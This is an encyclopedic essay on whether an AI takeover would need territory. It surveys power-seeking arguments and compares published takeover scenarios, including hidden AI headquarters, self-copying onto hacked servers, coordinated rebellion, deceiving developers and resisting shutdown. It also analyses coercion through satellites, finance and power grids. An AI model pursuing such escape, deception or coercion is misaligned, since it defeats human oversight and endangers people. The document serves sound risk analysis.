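# Whether an AI takeover would need to hold territory

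## What counts as an AI takeover, and what counts as holding territory?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain power over humanity that humans can no longer reverse. Some people think an AI could dominate humanity without occupying any land, by seizing control of energy, communications and finance, threatening mass destruction, or ruling through existing governments. Others think lasting control of people and infrastructure requires people or machines on the spot that can search, guard, repair, arrest or kill. The dispute matters for prevention because an AI that needed some sort of army would have to assemble it first, and people could watch for that.

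### Misaligned AI and the pursuit of power

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The term describes its goals, not how well it works. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. When the researchers moved the program to an environment with more keys than boxes, it kept skilfully collecting keys it had no use for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

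Some researchers expect capable misaligned systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "power" to mean things like money, computers or energy that help many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. A system that makes plans and understands its own situation would have a reason to acquire these things whatever its goal, and to avoid being turned off, since it can't achieve anything while off. Ngo and colleagues therefore expect such systems to acquire resources, spread copies of themselves and avoid shutdown. On whether they could succeed in taking power, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that AI systems may come to outperform people in many fields and may outnumber them, and that people will already have put them into armies and economies.

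The argument that AI will seek power is contested. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and present it as holding only under certain assumptions. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a rough probability, and estimated about a 5% chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. A year later he raised the estimate, which he calls highly unstable, to more than 10%. Whether a takeover would need to hold territory does not depend on these numbers, because the question assumes that an AI attempts one.

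A misaligned AI can also be powerful without having taken over. Bales separates power to do things from power over people. A researcher who cures cancer gains a great deal of power to do things without taking any from anyone else. The argument that an AI would seek power because power is useful supports only power to do things, so an AI would need some further reason to rule people. Bales gives two possible reasons. Human labour could serve the AI's goals, and people left free to act might switch it off or build a competitor.

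### Levels and kinds of power

*AI takeover using space assets*, a 2026 forum post on what an AI could do with hacked satellites, distinguishes three degrees of power over people. Disruption is temporary damage, coercion is sustained leverage that compels particular acts, and control is the lasting ability to dictate what happens.

A vandal who cuts the power cable to a block of flats causes disruption. The tenants have no electricity until an electrician comes, but nobody has done anything the vandal wanted. A landlord who turns off the water and electricity until an unwanted tenant leaves is using coercion. The American economist Thomas Schelling gives this example in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), and remarks that landlords prefer this method to removing tenants by force because steady pressure works as well and is less likely to start a fight.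 An owner who has changed the locks and now decides who lives in the building, and on what terms, has control.

Disruption ends when the damage is repaired, and coercion ends when the victim gives in or finds a way around the threat, such as another source of water. Control outlasts any single demand. A takeover is irreversible by definition, so a week without banks or a successful act of blackmail would not be one, however much harm it did. The forum post gives governance and territorial control as separate examples of control, so the definition leaves open whether an AI could have one without the other.

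In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. Brute force acts directly against the opponent's strength and succeeds, if at all, when it is used. Coercion acts on what the opponent wants and fears, and it works best when the threatened harm never happens. Unlike brute force, coercion requires the victim to know what the coercer wants and to believe that giving in will spare him the harm. It also requires that the two sides' interests not be wholly opposed, because coercion is a bargain, and a bargain needs an outcome that both sides prefer to the alternative.

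Brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration", Schelling writes, and this limit matters for the question of territory. Force alone can shut people out, drive them off or kill them, but almost anything else requires them to do something. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but to get him to jail without carrying him, he uses a hold that hurts until the man walks. American military doctrine distinguishes brute force from coercion, although *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, finds that for many years the doctrine used coercion terms in ways that ranged from problematic to simply wrong.

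Schelling then divides coercion by its purpose. Deterrence keeps someone from acting, while compellence, a term he coined, makes someone act. A driver who parks across a road deters others, who must choose whether to crash into him. Forcing him to move is harder, because another driver must go so fast that only the parked driver can still prevent the collision. A compellent threat therefore requires the threatener to act first and set a deadline. It must also specify how much compliance is enough, because a demand to "cooperate" is less complete than one to do nothing. The threatened harm must also leave the victim able to comply. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, though a dead captive couldn't tell him.

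An AI could make deterrent demands, such as "Do not switch off these machines," and compellent ones, such as "Keep the power stations running," which has no end date. Schelling argues that when compliance takes time, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage, or the ability to carry out the threat again. The distinction is less clear if people are already trying to shut the AI down, because making someone stop involves much of the same difficulty as making someone start.

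### Holding territory

The standard legal definition of occupation is Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, the rules on land warfare annexed to the Fourth Hague Convention. Territory counts as occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and the occupation reaches only as far as that authority "has been established and can be exercised". Whether a territory is occupied depends on the facts, not on a proclamation, and occupation does not make the occupier the owner. The drafters had the armies of states in mind, so the wording fits an AI awkwardly, but the idea still applies. Occupation is control of a territory and its population by an outside power, usually through its own forces there. Whether those forces must be inside the territory is still disputed, as in the case of Gaza after Israel withdrew its troops in 2005.

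Discussions of holding territory often conflate owning land, having forces on it, being able to strike it, and being obeyed there, but an actor often has some of these without the others. A foreign pension fund can own farmland in a country where it has no soldiers and no authority, and it keeps the land only while that country's courts uphold its title. The United States has kept a naval base at Guantánamo Bay for more than a century, but Cubans outside the fence do not take orders from the United States.

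Schelling observed during the Cold War that nobody believed the Russians could take Hawaii, though everyone accepted that they could kill people and destroy buildings there. He thought nuclear weapons had widened the gap between being able to destroy a place and being able to take it. An army used to have to beat the opposing army before it could do much harm to the people behind it, but a nuclear power can do that harm first.

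People can also obey without being invaded. In June 1945, French troops were holding part of northern Italy against American wishes. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew, and the French gave way because they depended entirely on those supplies. But an ally obeying on a single point falls far short of control. A more relevant case is a village with no police station, where people mostly obey the law but know that police can come from the next town. Much of the dispute over AI takeover is about whether this kind of lasting obedience could survive if nobody could come to enforce it.

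### What a takeover would have to secure, and how it might end

To keep the upper hand, a misaligned AI would have to secure four things permanently.

- People must be unable to switch it off. Copies help here, since anyone who wants to shut down a system that runs in many places has to find all of them.
- Its hardware must keep working and the electricity must keep coming. Chips, cooling equipment and power lines wear out. A self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour, could see to this alone. Any other AI would need people to do it.
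- It must have the resources its goals require, and the amount depends on the goals. Bales contrasts a trading system that has to give advice on one share within the next minute with a trading system that has to make money, without limit of time or quantity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the view that most goals a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) might pursue would call for abundant material resources, including energy and computing infrastructure.
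- No rival may be able to undo what it has done. The rival might be a government or another AI. Bales notes that people would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and that in a world with several powerful AIs they might ally with some against others.

The chips, power lines and raw materials an AI would need are in particular places. Its safety from shutdown and from rivals is less tied to location. That safety might come from guarding those places, from threats, or from there being nobody left to interfere. How much territory the AI needs therefore depends partly on whether humans are dead, ruled or bypassed.

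If an AI killed all humans, it would have no population to occupy. It also would not need to meet the conditions for successful coercion, because on Schelling's account killing is among the few things brute force can accomplish without the victim's help. But it would have no technicians, so if it were not yet self-sufficient, it would last only until its spare parts ran out. A self-sufficient AI would still need the land its machines stood on and drew resources from, but no people would be left to contest it.

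An AI that ruled humans would need them to obey, and this kind of takeover could require the most territory. Bales calls illegitimate power over people domination, and argues that an AI would have reason to exercise it only within a range of ability, the Goldilocks zone. A less capable AI could not rule, while a more capable one would do everything better itself, so it would gain little from human labour, and it would have little to fear from human anger. He leaves open whether the zone exists. If it does, people ruled by an AI within it would still have something to withhold. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is stronger than humanity and has no long-term stake in humanity's future. It finds that people could still make plunder unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough to live on, because the AI cannot steal what has not been produced. Outside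 the model, the threat works only if many people act on it together, and occupying troops have traditionally been used to break up such refusals.

Humans who are bypassed stay alive, possibly in comfort, but no longer make any major decisions. Bales calls this disenfranchisement. In one of his scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy, perhaps because humans have weapons destructive enough to make taking the Earth not worth the retaliation. Humans might also be bypassed without any plan. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post, quotes Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that even incremental progress could disempower humans without coordinated power-seeking, as machines become more competitive than people in work, decision-making and art. Bales excludes such cases because he reserves "takeover" for AI systems that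 actively seize power. Under a definition based on whether humans can reverse the outcome, these cases count once the loss is permanent.

A bypassing AI with modest goals might need only the land for its data centres, power plants and mines, and it might own or rent all of that lawfully. But Bales argues that an AI with unbounded goals could keep acquiring resources until people no longer had what they needed to live decently, and it could do this without ever giving them an order.

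## How do published takeover scenarios say an AI would gain power over people?

An AI starts out as software on computers that belong to someone else, so a takeover scenario has to explain how it gains lasting power over people. These explanations can be compared by what the AI controls, who does the physical work, and whether any force holds ground. Most of the ideas date from 2021 to 2023. The longer stories that appeared in 2025 combine them and add dates and characters.

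### A secret headquarters

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, addressed "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He considered whether AI systems would win if they attacked people, not why they might attack. He thought they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all humans even if none of them were smarter than a capable human, because there could be so many of them.

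He based his estimate of their number on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about how much computing a human-level AI might need. He assumed that training the system would take about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. The inputs are rough guesses, and the result counts only workers who can do what a person can do remotely from a computer, so none of them could replace a failed server.

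Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and fund all this through research and financial trading. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about those humans, and so should worry about disembodied AIs too.

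But his AIs do need some land. Most of their servers would be in a few places, which people could attack or shut down if the AIs' intentions became obvious. An appendix to the essay therefore describes the AIs acquiring at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build drones. Human allies could buy or rent it with money the AIs had helped them make, and the authorities might find it hard to detect because it would officially be human property. Alternatively, the AIs could exploit security holes to use a company's server farm as their headquarters while appearing to work for the company. If AIs were already operating many drones, they might defend territory openly or persuade a government to help.

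The headquarters would then grow until it had enough weapons and allies to make people hesitate to attack it, as Karnofsky says many relatively small countries do today. It could be underground or split among many sites. The AIs would go on the offensive only after that, by building overwhelming amounts of military equipment, hacking other people's equipment to take it over or disable it, or developing extremely powerful weapons. They would need land before they could do the rest, though they could start with very little.

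Keeping AI scarce would not rule this out, in his view. If people ran only a few human-level systems, an escaped system would have plenty of spare computing power to use. It could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find some allies and have them rent more servers. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, told readers of his sceptical essay that he found the military step implausible. Even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, he said, an AI would need a permit for a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. Skilled workers would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government.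 A deserted island would first need a port and an airport, which might take years to build, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world could produce small arms, but a global war would also require heavy equipment. Lee accepted that an AI smarter than he is might think of something he can't, but he still expected people to notice and stop it long before it became a global threat.

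More copies of the AI would not help much with these problems, since a building permit takes as long to get with a hundred million virtual workers as with one. Lee's objection is weaker against the parts of Karnofsky's scenario that need no new factory, such as taking over existing weapons or making a deal with a government, because these rely on machines and soldiers that others have already assembled.

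Carlsmith listed eleven mechanisms that could help or hinder an AI seeking power, including hacking, money, computing power, social influence, new technology and the capacity to destroy. He wrote the list partly to show that getting power is much harder than seeking it. For instance, manufacturing is hard to do in secret, because scientific and industrial work can require large, noticeable sites, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. The list has no separate entry for land, but it has two for physical work, which an AI might do through automated infrastructure, such as factories, vehicles and electrical grids, or through people. It could pay, persuade or threaten people, or make them promises, and how much it needed them would depend on how far the economy had already been automated.

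He also noted that in an open fight, an AI might lack the "return address" needed for retaliation, and diseases would not harm it. But the world's infrastructure is designed for human use, which would favour the human defenders.

An AI might also get a government to provide territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI could send its code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. Governments with little to lose would be the most likely to accept. The paper adds that an AI could gain bargaining leverage by breaking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. It also describes how people might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand while the AI feared they were about to shut it down, so each might strike first even if both preferred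 to cooperate. Such haste would leave an AI less time to build up a headquarters.

### Machines that people install themselves

An AI could take over using machines that people had handed to it, without building anything in secret. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on the scenario he considered the most likely route to catastrophe, described a world that had adopted AI everywhere before anything went wrong. In that world, AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, operate robots, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Few humans understand the most important areas of work, so people judge the systems by their results. Other AI systems do most of the monitoring and handle ordinary law enforcement.

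In this world, the people or machines that a takeover might need on the spot are already there and already depend on AI. Permits and suspicious workers are no obstacle, because governments and companies have asked for this. Christiano does not think the arrangement is bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, where people wait until they have good reason to trust AI systems, he expects those systems to be collectively capable of taking over.

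In Christiano's scenario, many AI systems would turn on people at about the same time. If only one system misbehaved, others would oppose or report it. But if all the most capable systems shared the same flaw, each would have reason to behave well while the others did, and to join in once it expected them to rebel. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup, though it differs from an AI-assisted coup, in which the plotters are people. A war could trigger the rebellion by making it harder for people to notice problems and intervene, or a few systems acting strangely could convince the rest that humans were losing control.

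Christiano offered this as a plausible outcome, with a probability in the tens of percent, not as a prediction. He said that if every deep-learning system then in use had tried to disempower humanity, people would probably have been all right. The scenario therefore depends on how much people have handed over to AI systems by the time those systems turn against them. An audience member asked whether AIs might first seize a single country, such as North Korea. Christiano said that would surprise him, but he thought smaller incidents were very likely. He worried that if developers trained systems not to repeat such incidents, the systems might learn to act only when they could do so on a much larger scale.

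Control could also pass to AI through advice. Ngo and colleagues sketch two ways AI could gain "key levers of power". In one, people use AI systems as personal assistants, which manipulate them emotionally, give them biased information and take over more and more decisions, including decisions about how to build the next generation of AI. Eventually the assistants effectively control large corporations or other influential organisations. Human employees can keep doing all the physical work, because they receive instructions through their usual managers and have no reason to notice a change. The sketch ends there and does not describe how the assistants would respond if a board or a court tried to remove them.

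*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a takeover in detail. An American company uses AI to automate its own research, and each generation of AI helps to build the next. Staff find evidence that one of these systems is deceiving them, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, the company continues because it fears falling behind China. The system designs its successor to be loyal to it, and the American government and armed forces come to depend on the successor's advice. The American AI and its Chinese counterpart then arrange what looks like a peace agreement between the two countries but serves the AIs. Meanwhile, robots build more robots in special economic zones, with government approval. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills most of them with biological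 weapons and uses drones against the survivors.

The AI in this ending commands forces on the ground without invading, because governments build the army and the robot factories themselves. They do so because they think they are competing with each other. This answers Lee's objection that officials would ask what a factory was for, since here the officials want the factory.

Lee finds this kind of scenario believable. He told a reader of Understanding AI that people who put AI in charge of everything would be in trouble if it turned against them. He concluded that people should keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, which he thought was a better use of effort than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. One reader proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another thought it would be enough to require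 an on-site operator to control any repair robot. A third objected that such limits would cost the economy more than making AI trustworthy would. Lee and Christiano therefore disagree mostly about whether people can refrain from handing control of the machines to AI, and commercial and military competition make that difficult.

### Weapons that remove the need to rule

The other sketch by Ngo and colleagues involves force from the start. AI systems design weapons more powerful than any that humans control, use hacking or persuasion to get into facilities that could make them, and then extort or attack people with them. Ngo and colleagues connect this to early takeover scenarios by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a few AIs rapidly invent and use groundbreaking technology. They also say that many other researchers worry more about gradually losing control to millions or billions of AI copies.

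They point out, as a precedent, that new technology has often given some groups an overwhelming advantage over others. A reader of Understanding AI drew the opposite lesson from the European conquest of North America. The reader argued that the Europeans won partly because they arrived with cannons and muskets, and that they would otherwise have needed decades to make metal tools and guns from scratch. An AI that can design a superior weapon is like a settler who knows how a musket works but has no forge. In the sketch, the AI gets to use somebody else's factory, so the argument's strength depends on whether an existing factory could make the weapon without its staff refusing or noticing.

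Two works from 2025 tell full stories in which an AI uses weapons of this kind. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, a company's most advanced system secretly gains control of the computers it runs on and copies itself elsewhere. It helps cause a war between the United States and China, then releases engineered diseases, and most people die. The AI cannot yet run an economy with machines alone, so at first it relies on survivors who work for it. In the end it keeps a few humans alive under its control.

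Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a slower story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, obtains money online and gets people to do laboratory work for it. It can't kill everyone at once, because people run the power stations and factories it depends on, so it spreads a disease that causes cancer. People then rely on AI to find treatments and use more AI and robots to replace the workers who have died. Humanity dies out only after Sable can manage without people.

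The AI does not occupy a populated country in either story. It uses disease instead of an army, and then has to control only a few industrial sites and their workers. But in both stories it has to keep enough people alive and working until it can replace them. This stage is difficult because the AI needs the workers' cooperation while it is killing their families, when they have most reason to find out who is responsible.

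Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow their story. They say that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would win, just as an amateur can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can predict that it will win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly compares people to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. These comparisons are a reasonable warning against treating one implausible step as a refutation, but they also make the claim hard to test, because no physical obstacle can count as evidence against it when the AI's methods are unknown. Carlsmith writes that people can't foresee every option open to such a system, but shouldn't assume that it would have every physically possible ability.

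### Checking each step

Work from 2026 puts more emphasis on separating the steps of such scenarios. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sorts the causes of catastrophe into misaligned AI acting on its own, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems. It also distinguishes extinction from irreversible civilisational collapse, in which some people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation, and from permanent disempowerment, in which AI rules or bypasses people for good.

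Sienicki and Sienicki describe a violent catastrophe as a chain of events: an AI causes physical harm, the harm spreads widely, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a disaster, and people fail to preserve or rebuild enough afterwards. They insist that each link needs its own evidence, because an argument for one doesn't establish the next. Humans live in many places and conditions, so an extinction scenario must also explain why none of them would adapt and survive. The weapons sketch by Ngo and colleagues doesn't go that far. *AI 2027* does include drones that hunt the survivors, so its AI needs a physical presence to kill people.

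In disempowerment scenarios, by contrast, people transfer important decisions to AI, their own ability to act declines, and eventually they have no realistic way to reverse the change. Sienicki and Sienicki write that delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In Christiano's scenario, people cannot reverse the change because the systems they would use to replace a rebellious AI have also rebelled. The sketch about personal assistants includes no such obstacle. A company whose managers have followed an AI's advice for years can still cancel the service, unless something prevents it.

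Among the sceptics, Lee objects to the step in this chain from money and plans to physical force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, in a discussion of economic growth, cites other critics who say that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. These delays matter most if the AI has to create its own means of violence before anyone notices, and much less if governments are already buying robots in large numbers for their own reasons.

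### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | What the AI holds | Who does the physical work | Does a force hold ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Servers, money and at least one headquarters | Human allies and unwitting workers, then robots | Yes, at the headquarters, before any wider attack |
| Carlsmith | Any mix of eleven sources of power | Automated machinery or people, depending on the economy | Left open |
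| Ngo and colleagues, assistants | Decisions in companies and other organisations | Human employees | No |
| Ngo and colleagues, weapons | New weapons and access to factories | Left open | Left open |
| Christiano | Most of the economy, law enforcement and war-fighting | Machines that people installed | Yes, through systems already in place |
| Clymer | Hidden copies, then industrial sites | Surviving people, then machines | Not in a populated country |
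| *AI 2027*, race ending | Government trust, the armed forces and robot factories | People, then robots | Yes, with government consent at first |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Money, copies and people's dependence on its medicine | People, then machines | No army |

Scenarios with similar endings can differ greatly in what they require beforehand. In both Clymer's scenario and the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI uses disease to kill most of humanity. But *AI 2027* has a robot economy in place before the attack, while Clymer's AI still needs human workers afterward.

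The scenarios split on whether people keep doing physical work for the AI, knowingly or not. If they do, the AI needs few machines of its own and may need no territory beyond the buildings that house its servers. Otherwise, it must already have enough robots to replace those workers, and the mines and factories that supply the robots.

Whether people could work for an AI without knowing it depends on the job. Lee is probably right that people assembling weapons would become suspicious. An engineer at a power station would have much less reason for suspicion, because the same grid supplies hospitals and data centres, and the job would not change if an AI took control of a data centre. Once the takeover became public, though, the engineer could refuse to work, and the AI would need either a way to make people return or machines that could do the job. Lee and Cotra have debated whether it could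 have such machines.

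## Would control of energy, communications and finance be enough?

A chokepoint is a place, network hub or service that many people depend on and cannot quickly replace. Governments use chokepoints to pressure countries they do not want to invade, and an AI that held no land might try the same. Its success would depend on how long people needed to find a replacement and whether they could take the chokepoint back.

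### How a hub gives power

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how such hubs form. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the points that already have the most connections. A bank that wants to exchange messages with other banks joins the system most of them use, which gives the next bank a stronger reason to join. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders were trying to replace the telegram and the telex and did not plan to build a weapon.

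Whoever controls a hub like this can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States has used SWIFT for both. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and searched them for terrorist financing, in secret until newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Iran's foreign minister made lifting the ban a top priority in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement lifted it.

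Many dependencies give no such leverage, because the victim soon finds a substitute. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) contrasts masks with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China restricted exports, American shops ran out. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and a typical new mine takes nine years to start producing. Even the American treasury secretary, in an optimistic forecast, expects that escaping China's leverage will take two years.

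The holder must also be able to hurt the target without hurting itself nearly as much. American tariffs on Canada did not meet this condition. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States, but American refineries and power grids rely on Canadian supplies, so Washington exempted most Canadian goods. Iran met it in 2026, when its own tankers kept sailing through the Strait of Hormuz while those carrying other countries' oil stayed away. An AI could meet it more easily with some services than with others. It could block one government's payments and let the rest through, but blacking out a region would also cut off any data centre there without its own generators.

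Schelling's point that the victim must be able to comply also applies to coercion through chokepoints. Iran could limit its nuclear programme and let inspectors confirm it. A demand that no one build a rival AI would be harder to meet, because no single government could promise that for the rest of the world or ever show that it had finished complying.

Farrell and Newman also argue that only states with physical or legal jurisdiction over a hub can exploit it, and that even those states need suitable laws and agencies. SWIFT obeyed because it was headquartered in Belgium, under EU law, and kept a copy of its records in Virginia, within reach of American subpoenas. An AI that broke into SWIFT's computers would have access but no jurisdiction. The staff could disconnect the machines and restore the records, and the banks could agree to ignore any instruction sent in the meantime. Using a chokepoint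 at sea has also usually required a physical presence. Portugal held fortified ports around the Indian Ocean, and the United States sent warships to blockade Venezuelan oil.

An AI might get around its lack of jurisdiction by acting through people who have it, but then it would be ruling through a government. An AI acting alone could do a great deal of damage before the government responded.

### An AI that holds only satellites

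The 2026 forum post that separates disruption, coercion and control also works through a case in which a superintelligent AI has taken over hundreds of commercial satellites, but no hardened military ones. It has no other infrastructure, and no robots, land, factories or human agents. It can persuade and manipulate people, and do online tasks that would take a competent person about ten minutes, such as buying shares or writing to an official. These limits are artificial, but they isolate what the satellites contribute.

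Navigation satellites broadcast the time as well as their position, and a lot of equipment on the ground relies on this time signal. Neighbouring mobile phone masts have to agree to within a few millionths of a second, and stock exchanges use the signal to timestamp their trades. Interference could ground aircraft in some regions, degrade phone networks and disturb markets. But large exchanges keep atomic clocks as a backup. Without a satellite signal, a rubidium clock stays accurate to a microsecond for about three days, and a caesium clock for about eight months. American aircraft can fall back on a network of radio beacons, although the aviation regulator has been retiring them. The post estimates that nearly all backups would come online within hours to weeks. Phone masts are less well prepared than exchanges, and nobody knows how many cash machines and card terminals have a backup clock.

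The AI would gain less from broadcasting. Under 5% of the world's communications go by satellite, and the rest can continue over cables. Banks and armed forces also authenticate their messages, so an AI could block them more easily than forge them. But it might cause real confusion for a while among ships and aircraft, in remote areas, and in regions such as sub-Saharan Africa and the Pacific islands, where most television viewers watch by satellite. According to the post, the AI probably would not control what people believe.

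Surveillance seems the most useful of the three to an AI because it can go unnoticed. With 500 observation satellites, the AI could photograph most places about every six hours, clouds permitting, in enough detail to follow a car but not to recognise a face. It might learn that an official owned an unexplained yacht and blackmail him, or estimate a retailer's sales from how full its car parks are and trade on the result. Governments could respond by moving sensitive work indoors.

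The post concludes that an AI that seized only satellites could easily cause disruption and could coerce people within limits, but its control would be temporary and local. The AI could not launch replacements for satellites it lost. People could turn off ground stations, fix the security holes, switch to cables, or shoot satellites down, which four countries have shown they can do. The balance would therefore shift towards people every week. This is one person's research, which its author describes as unfinished, but the reasoning holds for any hub that its owners can repair and its captor can't. It is less clear how well it applies to a power grid, because people have far fewer ways to do without electricity than without satellites.

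### What it costs to wait

A government facing an ultimatum can compare what it would lose by giving in with what it would lose by holding out until a substitute works. The loss from holding out is the daily loss from the outage multiplied by the number of days it lasts.

The forum post puts the cost of losing GPS, the American satellite navigation system, at $1 billion a day. The figure comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor and Gallaher, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for the American standards agency NIST, which estimates a loss of $30.3 billion over 30 days. Ports and shipping account for $10.4 billion of this, telecommunications for $9.8 billion, and electricity for less than $0.3 billion. Some ports would come to a standstill in the first few days and then recover as staff found other ways to work, though the backlog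 of containers would keep growing. Mobile networks would slowly deteriorate. In the planting season, the total loss could be up to 50% higher.

O'Connor and Gallaher recommend treating these numbers as rough, order-of-magnitude estimates. They left out aviation and defence, which makes the total too low. But they also assumed that the Russian, Chinese and European navigation systems would fail along with GPS, which raises it. GPS belongs to the American military, and the AI in the forum post holds only commercial satellites, so $1 billion a day probably overstates the damage it could do.

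The table below is calculated from rounded figures and assumes that the daily cost never falls. Fishman cites researchers at the US Geological Survey, who estimate that losing 30% of the supply of neodymium, a rare earth used in strong magnets, would cut American output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. That is about $1.6 billion a day over a year. The blackout is an invented case in which half of all economic activity stops. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day, so the blackout would cost $41 billion a day.

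| What the country loses | Cost per day | Time until a substitute works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | $1 billion | 30 days | $30 billion |
| 30% of its neodymium | $1.6 billion | 2 years | $1.2 trillion |
| Electricity, for six hours | $41 billion | A quarter of a day | $10 billion |
| Electricity, for a month | $41 billion | 30 days | $1.2 trillion |

Losing neodymium costs about as much per day as losing GPS, but the total cost is forty times as high because neodymium takes much longer to replace.

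Suppose the AI shuts down GPS and demands a single payment of $10 billion. Holding out for 30 days would cost $30 billion, so a government that trusted the AI not to demand more later should pay. If the AI instead demands 1% of national output every year, the government should refuse and wait, because the outage would have to last 300 days to cost as much as the first instalment of $300 billion. In the blackout, waiting would cost that much after little more than a week.

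So the calculation favours refusal if the threat is to satellites, and might favour submission if it is a long national blackout. Governments don't decide by this calculation alone. A long blackout would kill people in hospitals and unheated homes, which makes holding out harder than the figures suggest. But a government that accepted lasting control would give up the ability to refuse, and so could not limit what the AI asked for next. The forum post also supports refusal by comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about $9.6 billion a day, nearly ten times the cost of losing GPS, and its institutions survived.

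### A power cut, a frozen reserve and a dead satellite network

On 23 December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, though the companies' control systems did not work properly for months and staff had to keep operating some equipment manually. The attackers could operate the switches remotely, but with nobody at the substations they could not stop engineers from undoing their work. The attack shows the limits of disruption, but it is weak evidence about whether a city would have given in, because the attackers announced no demand.

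The largest recent use of financial power came in February 2022, when the G7 countries and the EU responded to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine by freezing about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Russia could not avoid the freeze because all the issuers of the currencies it held the money in had joined. Its central bank raised interest rates to 20% and the government restricted the movement of money abroad. Russia went on selling oil and gas, its economy shrank by only one or two per cent that year, and its army stayed in Ukraine.

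A reserve is a claim that someone else has promised to honour, so it is easy to cancel if they obey you. Most of Russia's frozen reserves were at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and had to follow Belgian and EU law. The freeze did not touch Russia's oil wells, farms and arms factories, or the people working in them. An AI that completely controlled the world's banking records would face the same limit. It could make a government's accounts unusable, but the government could then ration goods, print its own money and order its factories to keep going, as governments at war have often done. The AI would cause poverty and perhaps chaos, but it would not gain the country's obedience.

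In communications, the closest case is the cyberattack on Viasat, an American satellite company, a few hours before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and across Europe. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, but the turbines kept generating. Viasat took weeks to send out some 30,000 replacement modems. Ukraine did not wait for them, because the first terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, arrived within days.

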